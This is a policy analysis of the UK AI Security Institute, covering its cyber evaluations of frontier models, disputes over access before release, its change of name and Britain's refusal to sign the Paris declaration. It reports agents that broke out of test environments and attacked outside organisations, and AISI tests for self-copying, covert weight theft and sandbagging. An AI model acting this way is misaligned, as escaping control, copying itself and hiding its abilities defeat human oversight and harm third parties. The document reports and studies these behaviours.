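The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level puzzles. Before April 2025, no model had solved any puzzles at that level. The result that drew most attention came from "The Last Ones", a cyber range that simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. The institute estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the attack. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete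 it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

Anthropic later gave AISI a newer checkpoint. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that this version had finished the same range in 6 of 10 attempts. It was also the first model to complete "Cooling Tower", a second range that simulates an attack on industrial equipment.

| Model | "The Last Ones" | "Cooling Tower" | Source |
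|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Not finished; 16 of 32 steps on average | Not finished | AI Security Institute |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10; 22 steps on average | Not finished | AI Security Institute |
| GPT-5.5, in the system card | 1 of 10 | Not finished | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.5, in May | 3 of 10 | No success reported | AI Security Institute |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | AI Security Institute |

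Ten attempts are too few to give a precise success rate. If the attempts are independent, 3 successes out of 10 are consistent with a true rate of about 7% to 65%, and 6 out of 10 with a rate of about 26% to 88%. These ranges overlap so much that the rise from 3 to 6 is weak evidence of improvement by itself. The success on "Cooling Tower", where the first version had failed, makes real improvement more likely. The two figures for GPT-5.5 are another reason to be cautious about small differences.

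The simulation was also easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI told the model to attack and gave it access to a network that no staff were defending. The model was not penalised for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had been given access, but that the test could not establish whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. But AISI also capped the amount of text the model could process in each attempt, and performance was still improving at the cap, so an attacker with more money might do better.

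In response, AISI told organisations to cover security basics, such as installing updates, controlling access to their systems and keeping proper logs, and referred them to an existing NCSC scheme. The NCSC then published advice on using AI models to find vulnerabilities. AISI also began work on harder ranges with active defences, because undefended ones would soon be too easy to show differences between the strongest models. AISI's role was to inform other people's decisions. Nobody in government was required, or had the power, to decide whether Anthropic could release the model.

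Anthropic announced its own restrictions before AISI published anything, and there is no public evidence that AISI's findings prompted them. Two months later, Anthropic released an even more capable model to the public as Fable 5, with classifiers, programs that detect requests about cybersecurity and pass them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. AISI tested those safeguards too, so it had a part in the decision to release Fable 5, though the final decision was Anthropic's.

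The newer checkpoint showed, as AISI pointed out, that a later version of the same model can change the institute's estimate of what frontier AI can do, even if the developer has not launched a new product. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. A single test before launch can go out of date within months, so AISI needs developers to share their models early and keep sharing them.

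### The record of access

Complaints about access began within months of the Bletchley summit. In 2024 Politico reported that AISI had been unable to examine some developers' models before release. The Commons technology committee said this would undermine AISI's mission if true, and that any refusal would breach the reported agreement at Bletchley. It wanted the government to name any developer that had refused and give the developer's reasons, according to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*. The magazine asked the department whether AISI had tested every model that companies had agreed to share, but got no answer. The government never published a list, so outsiders cannot tell how serious the early refusals were.

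By 2026 the dispute had moved from whether AISI received models to how thoroughly it could test them. At the July hearing, Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP, said that AISI had been unable to verify the final configuration of GPT-5.5, which matches The Decoder's account. He also said that AISI had produced only interim results on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in a compressed testing period. Narayan disputed that AISI had been unable to evaluate the models, referred to the system cards, and offered the committee more detail.

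Narayan and Maynard were partly arguing about different things. Narayan was right that AISI had evaluated the models. OpenAI's card describes substantial cyber testing of GPT-5.5 by AISI, and Anthropic's lists four kinds of work on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Maynard's better point was about time, because a developer that controls the launch date also controls how long AISI has, and it can grant access to a model without leaving enough time to finish the tests.

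Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving it to AISI, the first time it had left AISI out of testing before release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the Business and Trade Committee, that Anthropic had given the model to no organisation outside the United States. He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in the same period, ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported.

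Later that month AISI's access to further OpenAI and Anthropic models came into doubt when the White House reportedly asked both companies to hold the models back until American agencies had reviewed them. AISI regained access after 17 days, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). In October Narayan confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Asked how secure the arrangement was, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (*UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, The Indian Express).

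### Narayan's case for voluntary access

Narayan gave the fullest defence of the system on 8 July 2026, twelve days before Starmer left office. Maynard had asked him whether it was satisfactory that AISI had no statutory authority to make companies hand over their models. Maynard went too far in adding that AISI was therefore not testing any of them, and Narayan corrected him. He then made an argument that can be set out in four steps:

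1. The leading developers are not incorporated in Britain and do not train their models there, which limits what British policy can do.
2. To his knowledge, no country, "certainly outside the United States", had gained access to models before deployment through a statute.
3. Britain had gained that access, alone among countries outside the United States, by building up the state's expertise.
4. Anyone who wants to replace this mechanism should therefore show that the change would not endanger the result.

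He did not oppose legislation in principle. He said writing the arrangement into law "might be a helpful improvement" at some point, but the important thing was the result.

#### Foreign developers

The first step is mostly true, although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. But a country can regulate what a company sells there even if the company is based elsewhere. In February, Narayan had told the human rights committee that AI developers were subject to British laws on data protection and equality. Parliament could make testing a condition of offering a model in Britain, wherever the developer had trained it.

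Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model to check the provider's compliance when the provider's documents are not enough, or to investigate systemic risks from the most powerful models. It can request access to the model, including its source code. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under Article 93 it can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Most of the companies concerned are American, but Anthropic offers its models in the European Economic Area through an Irish company, so European officials can deal with a legal entity in their own territory.

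Britain would have less bargaining power than the EU because its market is much smaller, and a developer that disliked a British law could launch late in Britain or not at all. Narayan could also reply that keeping a model off the British market would not protect Britain from it, since an attacker could use a model released only in California against a hospital in Leeds. This is a strong objection to relying on a national ban but a weaker one to compulsory testing, which is meant to find out what a model can do before someone uses it.

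#### No precedent outside the United States

The Commission's powers took effect 25 days after Narayan spoke, and even now they do not quite disprove what he said. The AI Act does not oblige a developer to give the Commission each new model before release, and the EU's power to investigate a model is different from the early access that AISI gets by agreement. Britain's voluntary system can therefore test a model earlier than the EU's compulsory one, but the Commission has the advantage if a company refuses to cooperate.

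The lack of a precedent is also weaker evidence than Narayan suggested about whether a law would work, because few governments had tried to obtain early access by law. Labour had itself proposed such a law and postponed it. Narayan also had to make an exception for the United States, the country with the strongest hold over the developers. It has provisions for testing AI under military rules, according to ITPro's *Reports*, so it has kept some legal means of testing their models in reserve.

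#### Whether expertise secured the access

The case depends most on the third step. Companies have reason to value AISI's skills. Its testers find faults that developers have missed, at no charge, and Davies says companies work with his team to strengthen their systems. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that independent evaluators and several other national institutes use Inspect, AISI's evaluation framework. A less skilled institute would have less to offer companies in exchange for access to an unreleased model.

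But expertise cannot be the whole explanation, because OpenAI gave CAISI the same two kinds of GPT-5.5 checkpoint as AISI, although CAISI has about a ninth of AISI's annual budget. CAISI's advantage is that it belongs to the companies' home government. Labour's promise of a law may also have helped AISI. Until 2025 ministers said publicly that they would make the testing agreements binding, which gave developers a reason to show that voluntary ones worked.

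The events of September 2026 are the best evidence that expertise does not guarantee voluntary access, though it may be necessary for it. AISI's expertise had not declined since the summer, but the institute lost early access to one model because Anthropic kept that model within the United States, and it temporarily lost early access to others after the American request. Narayan had called the access "very tenuous" in July, but he did not explain why a tenuous arrangement should be left without legal support.

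A British law might not have prevented either loss. If the US government told an American company to withhold a model and the British government told it to hand the model over, the company would probably obey the US government. A legal power to demand access would help most against a company that refused for its own reasons, such as a rushed launch or fear of an embarrassing result.

#### Who has to prove what

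Narayan's argument ends by putting the burden of proof on those who want change. That is reasonable if the present system is secure, but less so if companies or a foreign government can end it without notice. A fair comparison would weigh the chance that a law drives developers away against the chance that voluntary cooperation ends.

He did not say how a law might endanger access, but a company under legal compulsion might plausibly supply only what the statute requires. AISI now receives model versions with fewer refusals, and companies discuss its findings with its staff. A statute could require both, but it could hardly make a company's engineers helpful. A law that replaces the agreements therefore poses a real danger to access. The danger is smaller with a reserve power that leaves the agreements in place and applies only when a developer refuses. Narayan does not address that option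 in his argument.

### What access cannot do

Maynard's last question on the subject was "We cannot stop those models going out, can we?" Narayan agreed that Britain could not, and said it could not stop highly capable models coming out of China either. Chinese developers publish many of theirs as open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Narayan thought Britain had to prepare for the risks and adapt to them because it could not contain them all.

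AISI's measurements give this argument some support. The institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If a dangerous ability will be freely available within half a year, blocking one company's model does not remove the danger. But it could still allow several months to repair vulnerable systems, and AISI wrote in May that there was "a critical window to build resilience". Narayan's point is therefore a stronger objection to a ban as a permanent solution than to a power to delay.

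Maynard also quoted a government report, *AI Scenarios 2030*, which warned that AI could cause serious and "potentially even existential harms" if governments did not intervene. Narayan answered that this was one of several scenarios and was unlikely, but that he took it seriously because the harm would be so great. He proposed studying the models more deeply, investing more in AI, and making society more resilient. None of these measures would let a minister act against a developer whose model had failed AISI's tests.

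In August, after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken out of test environments and attacked outside organisations, Narayan told Reuters that the government would look at compulsory testing before deployment if regulation came to seem the right mechanism. He had taken the same position in July, but now explicitly applied it to forcing companies to submit their models.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose a different response to uncertain access. They want AISI to depend less on seeing models early and do more work that needs no developer's permission, such as helping to set standards for the British firms that check AI systems and researching ways to verify what AI agents do. AISI could then stay useful even if a company or the White House shut it out again. But ministers would not learn from this work what an unreleased model could do, and Sunak gave the need to learn that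 as his reason for creating the institute.

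## The change of name from AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute (AISI), launched fifteen months earlier, would become the AI Security Institute. Earlier that week Britain had declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. The change raised the question of which harms AISI would test for, and so what ministers would learn about frontier models.

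### What Kyle announced

Kyle's department said in a press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that the name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, including the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. AISI would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said AISI's staff were scientists, not politicians, and did not decide what counted as discrimination. He thought the change matched what most people would expect of such a body.

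AISI also gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office on subjects including AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. AISI would assess the scientific capabilities of frontier models with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence. The release also listed the Laboratory for AI Security Research and the NCSC as partners. Kyle told AISI to take a leading role in testing open and closed models from any country.

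The department called the announcement a "reset", yet quoted Kyle as saying that the institute's work "won't change". Tech Brew (2025) reported that Politico had nevertheless noted several shifts in language.

The press release did not mention loss of control, one of AISI's four original subjects, but Kyle gave it a prominent place in his speech. He said AISI's researchers wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control, and called the loss of control over advanced systems "catastrophic", the warning that Sarah Olney later recalled. Ten days after Munich, in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons technology committee, Kyle (2025) again wrote that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them.

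### What AISI had studied before

Bias was part of AISI's remit from the start. When Rishi Sunak launched the institute, the government said it would explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI. The institute's founding paper also put both safety and security in scope.

AISI did test for bias. In February 2024 the AI Safety Institute (2024) described an experiment in which a language model played a teenager's friend and recommended a career. The researchers varied the teenager's sex and the parents' occupations to see whether the advice changed. When they told the model that a teenager interested in French and history had affluent parents, it recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4%. For the same teenager with less affluent parents, the figures were 13% and 74%. The researchers also repeated an earlier study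 of image generators with newer models and found that the stereotypes persisted.

But AISI was already turning to other effects on society. In the same paper it said it would focus on psychological and epistemic effects, meaning effects on people's minds and beliefs. None of the posts the AI Security Institute lists for the following year has "bias" in its title. Kyle therefore seems to have ruled out a subject that AISI's researchers had largely stopped studying a year earlier, under the Conservatives.

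The Conservatives had also widened the remit in May 2024, when they announced £8.5 million in grants for research on how society could adapt to AI. The UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding set to break new grounds* gives the spread of fake images and misinformation as a suitable subject. AISI announced twenty recipients in April 2025, after the change of name.

### What ended, continued and grew

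Three months after Munich, the AI Security Institute published its priorities in *Our Research Agenda*. The table compares the institute's 2024 plan with that agenda and its later publications.

| Line of work | Before February 2025 | Afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and discrimination | Tests of career advice and image generators | Outside the remit | Ended |
| Cyber, chemical and biological misuse | A priority for testing before release | Two of six risk areas | Continued |
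| Loss of control | Tests of autonomous systems | Tests of self-copying and sabotage; grants for alignment research | Grew |
| Persuasion and influence | Research on human-like chatbots | Studies of persuasion, voters and flattery | Grew |
| Wider effects on society | Grants to outside researchers | A research programme of its own | Grew |
| Crime other than cyberattacks | No separate team | Criminal misuse team | New |

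Loss of control received more attention after the name change than before. By May 2025 AISI had built a set of 50 tasks to measure whether a model could copy itself across the internet. One of them tests whether a model can secretly steal a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, while doing a legitimate job. AISI also planned to study sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms in a test. This research matters to Britain's policy of testing AI rather than banning it, because a dangerous model that can hide its abilities from testers can look safe.

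AISI also began to fund alignment research outside government. Its Alignment Project opened with £15 million, according to Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme to Tackle Risks*. By February 2026 it was supporting 60 projects, and new partners had helped bring the total to £27 million. The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* gives as its first aim stopping AI systems from taking actions that endanger "our collective security". Researchers usually call this an AI safety problem, but the wording lets it fit easily within the work of a security institute.

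AISI also continued to study AI's effects on society, apart from bias. Its agenda includes a societal resilience programme, which AISI described as new for 2025. The programme covers overreliance on AI, unstable markets caused by interacting AI agents, and economic threats from changes in the labour market. AISI's researchers also study persuasion, one-sided emotional bonds with chatbots, and influence that people do not notice. After the change of name, they published research on whether chatbots misinform voters and why models flatter their users. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, has chapters on loss of control and societal impacts.

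Cyber misuse was only one of the six risk areas in AISI's agenda, and the institute has continued to study chatbot misinformation and effects on society. This contradicts the early reading in TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity*, which treated those two subjects as part of a wider idea of safety, distinct from security.

The criminal misuse team, the main addition in February, took longer to build. UKTN (2025) reported that AISI was still advertising for someone to lead the work in July 2025. The researchers had already asked a range of models for help with crimes such as embezzlement, rewording the requests many times. Another model graded each answer as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal. AISI acknowledged that these tests used only text and a single exchange, and measured only whether a model complied. The tests could not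 show how much more crime people would commit with a model's help.

Child abuse images featured prominently in Kyle's announcement but appear in the agenda only as an "emerging area" that AISI was exploring. AISI published its approach to them in December 2025, and a method for testing AI assistance with fraud and cybercrime followed in early 2026.

Publications are an imperfect measure of AISI's priorities because they do not show how it divides its staff and money. AISI wrote that it could not publish the full scope of its methods and objectives because the work was sensitive, and it left its research on dual-use science out of the agenda. Its work for defence and intelligence bodies may therefore have grown more than the public record shows. That record is weaker evidence that security work stayed the same size than that research on loss of control and on society continued.

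### Why ministers changed the name

Civil society groups objected that the government was narrowing its idea of harm. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect society, was "deeply concerned" that ministers had explicitly removed bias from AISI's scope, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. He told LBC it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for the harms it had promised to tackle through AISI. In comments quoted by UKAuthority, he described the new name and Britain's refusal to sign the Paris AI summit declaration as signs of a turn from safety towards national security.

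Kyle gave a partial answer in his letter to Onwurah, writing that his department was dealing with bias through its work on AI assurance and through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which helps develop solutions to discrimination. He did not claim that either would examine frontier models before their release, as AISI could. Birtwistle was therefore right about discrimination, though AISI's later research on society and persuasion counts against the fear that it would study only national security.

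The AI Now Institute, an American research group, objected to the defence partnership. It took the agreement as a sign that Britain was turning its attention to using frontier AI in defence and national security, where the systems' own cyber vulnerabilities could create new threats. Kyle had announced only a joint assessment of what the models could do. This could help the military decide whether to use the models, but the announcement did not commit it to using them.

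Many journalists thought the new name was a signal to the US government. Axios (2025) and Fortune (2025) reported the change alongside Vice President JD Vance's Paris speech, in which he dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". Fortune also noted that President Trump had just revoked Biden's executive order on AI. Bloomberg Law's *UK Revamps AI Strategy Following Vance’s Push for Tech Dominance* (2025) described Britain as reshaping its strategy to align better with the United States.

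The timing supports this reading but does not prove it. Kyle's promise that the institute would stay out of freedom of speech is better evidence. AISI had not listed freedom of speech among its evaluation priorities in 2023 or 2024, so the promise ruled out work its researchers had not planned. It makes more sense as reassurance for people who suspected government AI bodies of policing opinion, a suspicion common among Trump's supporters. But Kyle also warned strongly about losing control of AI, which he is unlikely to have done if he wanted only to please Vance. None of these reports shows that the American government asked for the change.

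Ministers and AISI's leaders said the new name described existing work more accurately. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, said it had focused on security from the start. In a video report by Brooksl, Kyle said he wanted to "be honest with the public about the work we're actually doing", which he had seen for himself over six or seven months as technology secretary. In his written statement to Parliament, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025), he went further and claimed that the name better reflected priorities the team had "always focused on". The career advice experiment shows this was not quite true.

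Hogarth and Kyle had an interest in reassuring staff and companies, but a critic with no such interest also saw continuity. Writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Bhatti complained in *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* that Britain was "doubling down" on narrow AI risk. She would have preferred an institute that helped people use AI.

These explanations are compatible. The change made little difference to most of AISI's researchers beyond the name, but it removed discrimination from the institute's remit. The wording was probably chosen with the US government in mind, but the research that followed was not what Vance's speech had suggested.

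### The American institute's change of name

In June 2025 the American government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) treats the British and American changes as part of the same turn away from AI safety. But Britain had renamed its institute four months earlier, so it was not copying the American name. The word "Security" in the British name still refers to danger, whereas "Standards" and "Innovation" suggest help for industry.

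The two bodies still work together. In late 2024, under their old names, they jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 and published the results. In July 2026 they published a joint assessment of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models. The choice of model fits Kyle's instruction to test AI wherever it comes from and suits an American government that wants to know how far behind its rivals are.

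### What the language of security justifies

Calling AI a security problem gives ministers a reason to keep test results secret. The Conservatives had promised "publicly accountable evaluations" in AISI's founding paper and said the institute would make its work available to the world. By February 2024 AISI was keeping the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation of the tests, and it planned to publish only some results. When Kyle ordered tests of models from every country, he said the government could not discuss the results publicly but would share them with allies. Secrecy is sensible when a result could help an attacker, but it also leaves MPs with less evidence on whether Britain needs a law.

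Security is also a reason for the state to do the testing itself. A private auditor can check a recruitment tool for bias, but is unlikely to know what the intelligence services know about weapons. Sunak had used this argument to justify founding the institute. Kanishka Narayan put it in Labour terms in July 2026, when he told the Business and Trade Committee that AISI was among the best examples of "a true Labour vision of state capacity".

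The same language could justify compelling companies, since governments often override them when national security is at stake. British ministers can already block a takeover on those grounds. At Munich, Kyle said that losing control of advanced AI "must be avoided at all costs", then assured developers that testing was not a barrier to market access or innovation. He did not mention the frontier AI bill, although it was still government policy.

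At Munich, Kyle said that AISI's research had made the risks clear and that current safeguards were insufficient. If so, Sunak's 2023 argument that ministers knew too little about the risks to compel anyone was no longer a good reason to rely on voluntary access. The better reason was that Britain might lose the companies' cooperation if it compelled them, but Kyle did not make that argument there.

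He did support one ban in the same speech, the government's plan to make it illegal to own AI tools optimised to produce images of child sexual abuse. Banning these tools would not prevent any legitimate use, but banning a frontier model would prevent many. This is a strong reason not to ban frontier models, but a much weaker reason not to require testing.

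## The refusal to sign the Paris summit declaration

Britain and the United States declined to sign the closing declaration of the AI Action Summit in Paris, three days before Peter Kyle announced the institute's new name in Munich. France and India chaired the summit on 10 and 11 February 2025. It was the third in the series that Rishi Sunak had begun at Bletchley Park, and Britain had endorsed the joint statements of the first two.

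### What the declaration contained

The declaration, formally the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (AI Action Summit, 2025), is mostly about spreading the benefits of AI. Its signatories wanted to give more countries access to the technology and to make it "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". They also hoped to encourage innovation without letting a few firms dominate the market, improve working life, make AI sustainable, and coordinate its governance internationally.

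Alongside these aims, nine countries, including France, Germany, India and Kenya, founded a platform to support public-interest AI with data, computing power and technical help. The signatories welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use and backed a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs. They also reaffirmed a commitment to start a Global Dialogue on AI governance and an independent scientific panel, both outlined in a United Nations agreement.

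The declaration contains no prohibition, no duty to test models and no red lines, which are behaviours or uses of AI that states agree never to allow. Its one paragraph on trust and safety commends the Bletchley and Seoul summits, notes the voluntary commitments made there, and promises more work on transparency and on risks to "information integrity". A footnote limits the declaration to civil uses of AI. Signing would not have committed Britain to ban, license or examine any model, so the refusal can't count as a decision against prohibition.

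The French presidency's list of signatories, issued on 11 February, names 57 countries, including China, India, Japan and Canada, and prints Estonia twice. It also names 15 other bodies, including the United Nations and the AI company Hugging Face. Press counts varied, and two days later Climate Action's *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI* (2025) put the number of countries at 61. Six of the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration are missing from the French list: Britain, the United States, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Absence from the list does not show that the last four refused to sign.

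### London's reasons

The government said it agreed with much of the declaration. According to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, the government objected that the text lacked "enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security and the challenge AI poses to it".

Downing Street also said that the declaration did not reflect its position on "opportunity and security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025). This phrase is more ambiguous than the first explanation, because a text that neglects national security is too weak, while one that neglects opportunity might be too restrictive. The government did not say which passage raised its concerns about opportunity.

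Ministers kept to these general terms when pressed. Feryal Clark, the AI minister, said on the day that there were "areas within the agreement that we didn't quite agree with" (Figueiredo and Hersey, 2025, *UK just 'didn't agree' with parts of AI summit declaration, minister says*). In March she told an MP that Britain had "worked hard to agree text" balancing opportunity with security but could not reach agreement on every part (Parallel Parliament).

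Britain probably had time to think about its decision. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) shows that on 7 February EU officials were circulating a version "to be adopted" at the summit. British officials, who by Clark's account worked closely with the French throughout, presumably knew the main wording by then.

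In April the Liberal Democrat peer Baroness Kramer asked which words the government had wanted to remove. Lord Vallance, the science minister, offered to write to her with "the precise details" (Parallel Parliament, *All 1 Debates between Lord Vallance of Balham and Baroness Kramer*, 2025). In July the Earl of Effingham, a Conservative, asked again why Britain had refused to sign. Baroness Twycross, the minister for gambling and heritage, who was answering that day, replied by letter, repeating the February statement almost word for word without identifying any passage the government had objected to (Twycross, 2025).

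On the frontier bill, she wrote in her letter that the government was "clear in our ambition to bring forward AI legislation", six days after Clark had left legislation out of her answer on the institute's powers. But she added that any law "must fit within a broader global approach to AI security". That made British legislation depend partly on an international agreement, five months after Britain had declined to sign the most recent one.

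Twycross, like the government's original statement, said that Britain had signed other agreements in Paris, on sustainability and cybersecurity, but neither she nor the spokesperson named them. If Britain was willing to sign a text on sustainability, the word "sustainable" in the declaration's title was probably not its main objection. *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation*, a newsletter article, reports that Britain and the United States also did not sign two other statements, one about workers and one in favour of human oversight of autonomous weapons.

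### Washington's reasons

The American government gave no formal explanation, according to the Law Gazette, so the best guide to its thinking is the speech that Vice President JD Vance gave at the summit. He had not come to discuss AI safety, he said, but "to talk about AI opportunity". Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025) gives his four main points:

1. American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", and the United States wanted to be other countries' preferred partner.
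2. Excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.
3. AI had to stay free of ideological bias, and nobody would turn American AI into a tool of censorship.
4. The administration would support AI that created jobs for American workers.

Vance wanted international rules that would foster AI instead of strangling it. He objected to the EU's laws on online content and data protection, which he thought burdened American companies, and said that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments "tightening the screws" on those companies.

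In his speech, he mentioned security mainly to warn about suppliers. The German broadcaster DW quoted him as saying that a country which bought cheap technology from an authoritarian state was chaining itself to a master that would try to seize its information infrastructure. LBC's *UK appears not to have signed leaders' declaration at AI summit* (2025) cited reports from Paris which suggested that the Americans also disliked the declaration's wording, including its references to "sustainable and inclusive AI".

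The two governments gave nearly opposite public reasons for refusing to sign. Britain complained that the declaration had too little on governance and security, while Vance worried about too much governance. Downing Street insisted that its decision "isn't about the US", and Silicon UK's *US, UK Refuse To Sign AI Declaration* relayed a report that Keir Starmer's spokesperson claimed not to be aware of the American position. The next morning another minister, Alex Norris, denied that Britain was simply following the US, according to LBC's *Refusal to sign AI declaration was 'based on what's best'* (2025).

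The British government's denials that it followed the United States prove little, because it would have been unlikely to admit it. Its stated reasons are easier to check, because Britain had endorsed two earlier texts on the same subject.

### Was Paris weaker on security?

The texts are the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) and the statements that leaders and ministers agreed at Seoul in May 2024, which appear together in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

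| Subject | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst harm described | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | "Severe risks" | Risks to information integrity |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology | Help for non-state actors seeking chemical or biological weapons | Nothing |
| Loss of human control | Problems of control and alignment | Deception, self-copying and evasion of oversight | Nothing |
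| Testing | Developers responsible for safety, including through testing | Outside evaluation of frontier models; institutes to share test data | Auditing, as one subject for joint projects |
| Limits on risk | None | Plan to propose shared thresholds before Paris | None |
| Legal duties | None | None | None |

The British government was right that the Paris text was weak on security. It contained little about the dangers that had brought governments to Bletchley, or about testing, the part of AI policy on which Britain had spent the most money and built its reputation.

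The strongest point in Britain's favour is the declaration's lack of risk thresholds. At the Seoul summit, 27 countries and the EU planned to identify the level at which a frontier model's risks would be severe unless reduced, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. In the UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, presented this as the start of a second phase of safety work. The Paris declaration does not contain such proposals or refer to the plan.

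Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines* overstated what the countries had promised. A threshold of this kind marks the point where precautions become necessary, and a developer that took them could still release its model. But the thresholds would have given governments an agreed standard for judging test results, which the institute's evaluations lacked. Britain, which had co-chaired the Seoul summit, had good reason to complain that Paris had dropped the idea, but Twycross's letter does not mention it.

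The complaint about governance is less convincing. The Paris declaration was vague, calling for "a global reflection" on questions from safety to linguistic diversity. But the agreement at Bletchley, where Britain hosted the meeting and drew up the guest list, was no clearer. Governments there resolved to work through "existing international fora and other relevant initiatives" and accepted that their approaches might differ.

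A weak text does not necessarily justify a refusal, either. Of the ten countries that endorsed the leaders' declaration at Seoul, all but Britain and the United States signed in Paris. Australia, one of the eight that signed, described the new statement as building on Bletchley and Seoul in *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement*. Signing would not have stopped Britain from testing models or from pursuing the thresholds with willing partners. A government might still refuse in protest at the summits' drift away from safety, but a protest works better when the government explains what it wanted instead.

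### How others read the decision

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint what exactly in that statement the government disagrees with". Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checking organisation Full Fact, thought Britain risked its "hard-won credibility" as a leader on safe and trustworthy AI. Peers later made the same charge in Parliament. Lord Clement-Jones asked whether a government that had hosted the Bletchley summit and signed at Seoul was now going backwards, and Vallance replied that it was "most certainly not", as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI* (2025).

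Dudfield's argument depends on the declaration being about safety, and very little of it was. Britain's standing on safety rested more on the institute's work than on signing the declaration, and the institute still had its staff, budget and agreements with companies. But Britain did lose influence over the summit series, because it could no longer easily urge others to honour a common text after rejecting one without saying what was wrong with it.

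The decision also had supporters, but their reasons differed from the government's. Tim Flagg, chief executive of the trade body UKAI, questioned how the industry could reconcile environmental responsibility with its growing need for energy. He cautiously welcomed the refusal as a sign that ministers would be pragmatic and keep opportunities to work closely with American partners, which was close to the motive that Downing Street denied.

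### New Delhi, February 2026

Britain endorsed the next summit's declaration. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries as endorsers, including Britain, the United States, China and Russia, along with the EU and a United Nations agricultural fund.

The New Delhi Declaration commits its signatories to even less than the Paris one. Its seven themes include access to computing resources, skills and energy efficiency, and under most of them governments only "take note of" or "recognize" a voluntary scheme. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that the declaration contained no concrete commitments. Frontier companies separately endorsed two voluntary commitments, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

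The governments acknowledged the importance of secure systems and of "industry-led voluntary measures". They noted a new online collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice called the Trusted AI Commons. Like the Paris text, the declaration does not mention weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control or thresholds for severe risk. It also leaves out the Bletchley and Seoul summits, which the Paris signatories had commended.

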